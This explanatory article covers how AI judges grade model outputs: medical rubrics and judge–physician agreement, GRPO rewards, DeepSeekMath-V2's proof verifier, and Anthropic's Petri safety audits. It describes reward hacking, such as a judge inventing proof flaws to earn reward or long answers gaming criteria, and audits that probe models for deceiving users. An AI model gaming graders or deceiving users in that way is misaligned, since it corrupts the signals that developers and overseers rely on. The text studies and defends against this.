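Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 8 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 3 for listing other warning signs. It takes off 6 points for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. A response that says to call an ambulance and recommends a dose gets 8 − 6 = 2 points out of a possible 15, or 13%. A single yes/no verdict would not show that the response contained both good and dangerous advice.

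The usual judge is GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the benchmark's original check of this judge by comparing 3,000 of its verdicts with those of physicians. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F-scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts equally. The score was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though physicians often disagreed.

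The same paper used GPT-4.1 to grade the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results. The grading required 41,180 verdicts, too many to make by hand, and the paper's human coders had no clinical training.

Physicians also disagreed often in a Japanese version. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine. Before discussing their differences, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria (kappa 0.51).

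The judge also changed its verdict on 7.3% of criteria when it graded them again. This matters less for a benchmark's total than for a single response. If the changes are independent and equally likely in either direction, the share of criteria met typically shifts by about 0.9 percentage points over all 1,022 criteria, but by 7.5 points on a response with 13 criteria.

Errors in the criteria don't average out in the same way. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted criteria with a plain machine translation on the same 18 models. The two versions ranked the models similarly, but the verdicts differed on 17.7% of the modified criteria. If only the name of a cough syrup had been changed in one criterion, even a judge that applied it perfectly would have penalized a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients.

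A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark's standard score is adjusted for length. Long responses can meet more criteria by mentioning more things, so grading one response at a time doesn't remove the advantage of length.

### Why a percentage needs single-answer verdicts

All three benchmarks report how much a model got right, and comparing two models' answers can't produce that number. Suppose a perfect judge compares models A and B on every question and calls a tie when both are right or both are wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, two very different pairs of models give the same results:

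| A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 24% | 14% | 62% |
| 80% | 70% | 24% | 14% | 62% |

The comparisons do show the gap between the models. A wins when only A is right, and B wins when only B is right, so

A's share of wins − B's share of wins = A's accuracy − B's accuracy.

This holds even if the models' errors are correlated. But turning the gap into a percentage requires the accuracy of at least one model, and measuring that takes a verdict on each of its answers. If the judge is imperfect, the percentage must also be corrected for false acceptances and false rejections.

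Measuring overconfidence also requires judging each answer on its own, because Phan and colleagues compare each model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. A comparison showing that one model's answer is better than another's doesn't show that a stated confidence of 90% was justified.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader turns each answer into a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets an advantage:

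advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

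If all eight attempts are wrong, an accurate yes/no judge gives each a reward of 0. Every reward then equals the average, so the question has no effect on training. The same is true if a judge compares the attempts in pairs and calls every pair a tie. But if the judge has to pick winners, some wrong attempts get above-average rewards, and training makes them more likely.

Comparisons also hide the failure from developers. When every attempt is compared with every other, each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate is always 50%, whether the attempts are all right or all wrong. With yes/no verdicts, an average reward of 0 shows that the question is too hard for the model or that something is wrong with the question or the grader.

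GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so it uses scores relatively even when the grader scores each answer separately. An absolute scale therefore matters less for GRPO than for a benchmark. Comparing wrong attempts can also help when one is closer to a solution, though a score that allows partial credit can reflect that difference too.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs without a reference

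A final answer is easy to check against a key, but a model can reach a correct one through faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a judge to find errors in proofs without a reference solution, then used the judge to train a model to write proofs.

They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The judge learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with this reward:

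reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

Predicting 0.5 for a proof that deserves 0 earns 0.5, and predicting 1 earns nothing. A reply in the wrong format earns nothing either.

Models trained against a grader can learn to earn credit without being correct. When assessing a flawed proof, the judge could get full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues trained another grader to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the judge's reward by this grader's rating, so a correct score with invented flaws could earn no reward.

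The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same, so measuring only score accuracy would have missed the improvement. However, the ratings came from the same grader that had supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

The model that writes proofs also has to rate its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

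The self-assessment score is high when the model's rating of its proof matches the judge's and its analysis holds up. If the analysis gets full marks whenever the ratings match, the rewards are:

| The judge's score | The model's rating of its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

This provides a training signal even when every proof fails, because a model that admits its errors receives a higher reward than one that claims success. The difference in reward trains the model to recognize a failed proof, which may help it revise the proof but doesn't directly teach it to find a correct one.

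As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find and label. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by combining many verdicts:

1. The judge analyzes each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the other grader checks it m times. A majority has to confirm the problem.
3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
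4. If none of the reported problems holds up, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure is closer to the strict rule, under which one objection is enough to reject a proof, than to a majority vote. Checking each objection helps prevent sound proofs from being rejected for invented flaws. The procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

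On difficult problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It ranks the proofs by average score, revises the best using the criticisms from those checks, and stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

If 64 checks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would escape all of them about 0.1% of the time. But checks by the same model aren't independent, so the real chance of missing it is higher.

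Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the contest results don't depend on the trained judge. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90.

On 91 problems from outside those contests, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro according to the researchers' own judge. This result is less convincing because the test may have favored DeepSeekMath-V2, the only one of the three trained to score well with that judge.

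### Rewards from comparisons

Comparisons are more attractive as rewards when answers are not clearly right or wrong. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses tournaments within each group of attempts to train models that write long, open-ended answers. The paper also tests a simpler system in which a judge compares every pair of attempts at the same request. Each attempt's reward is its win rate, so an attempt that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or 0.71.

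The paper compares the pairwise system with two kinds of reward that score each answer on its own, one using a single overall score and the other using separate scores for the points on a rubric. Its stated reason for including the pairwise system is to isolate the effect of replacing independent scores with direct comparisons.

Such controlled tests are rare. DeepSeekMath-V2 and *Tournament-GRPO* differ in verdict format, but also in task, models, training data and amount of judging. DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results therefore show that single-answer grades can support very good training, but not that comparisons would have done worse with the same effort. Singh and colleagues' training experiment came closer to a fair test, but it also varied the number of ratings.

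The benchmarks are limited as evidence in the same way. Their developers combined single-answer grading with short questions, reference answers or detailed criteria, so the low error rate in Wei and colleagues' checks could be due more to the reference answers than to the single-answer format.

### Scoring transcripts in safety audits

Developers also use single-answer grading to look for bad behavior by AI models. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, takes a short description of something to investigate, such as whether a model will deceive a user. An auditor model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript on several safety-related dimensions. People review the most worrying transcripts.

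In a pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. One run of each instruction on each model would produce 1,554 transcripts. Scoring them separately takes one reading of each, whereas comparing every pair would take about 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons would also be less useful, because they show only which transcript is better. If one model deceives a user badly and another does so mildly, both transcripts are failures that need attention.

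Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. It includes more than 170 starting instructions, and its judge applies the same rubric to every transcript.

People who review only the worst-scoring transcripts can catch false alarms, but they will miss bad behavior that the judge scored as harmless. To find those cases, they also need to read a random sample of the transcripts with good scores. If 1% of those transcripts contain a failure that the judge missed, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.
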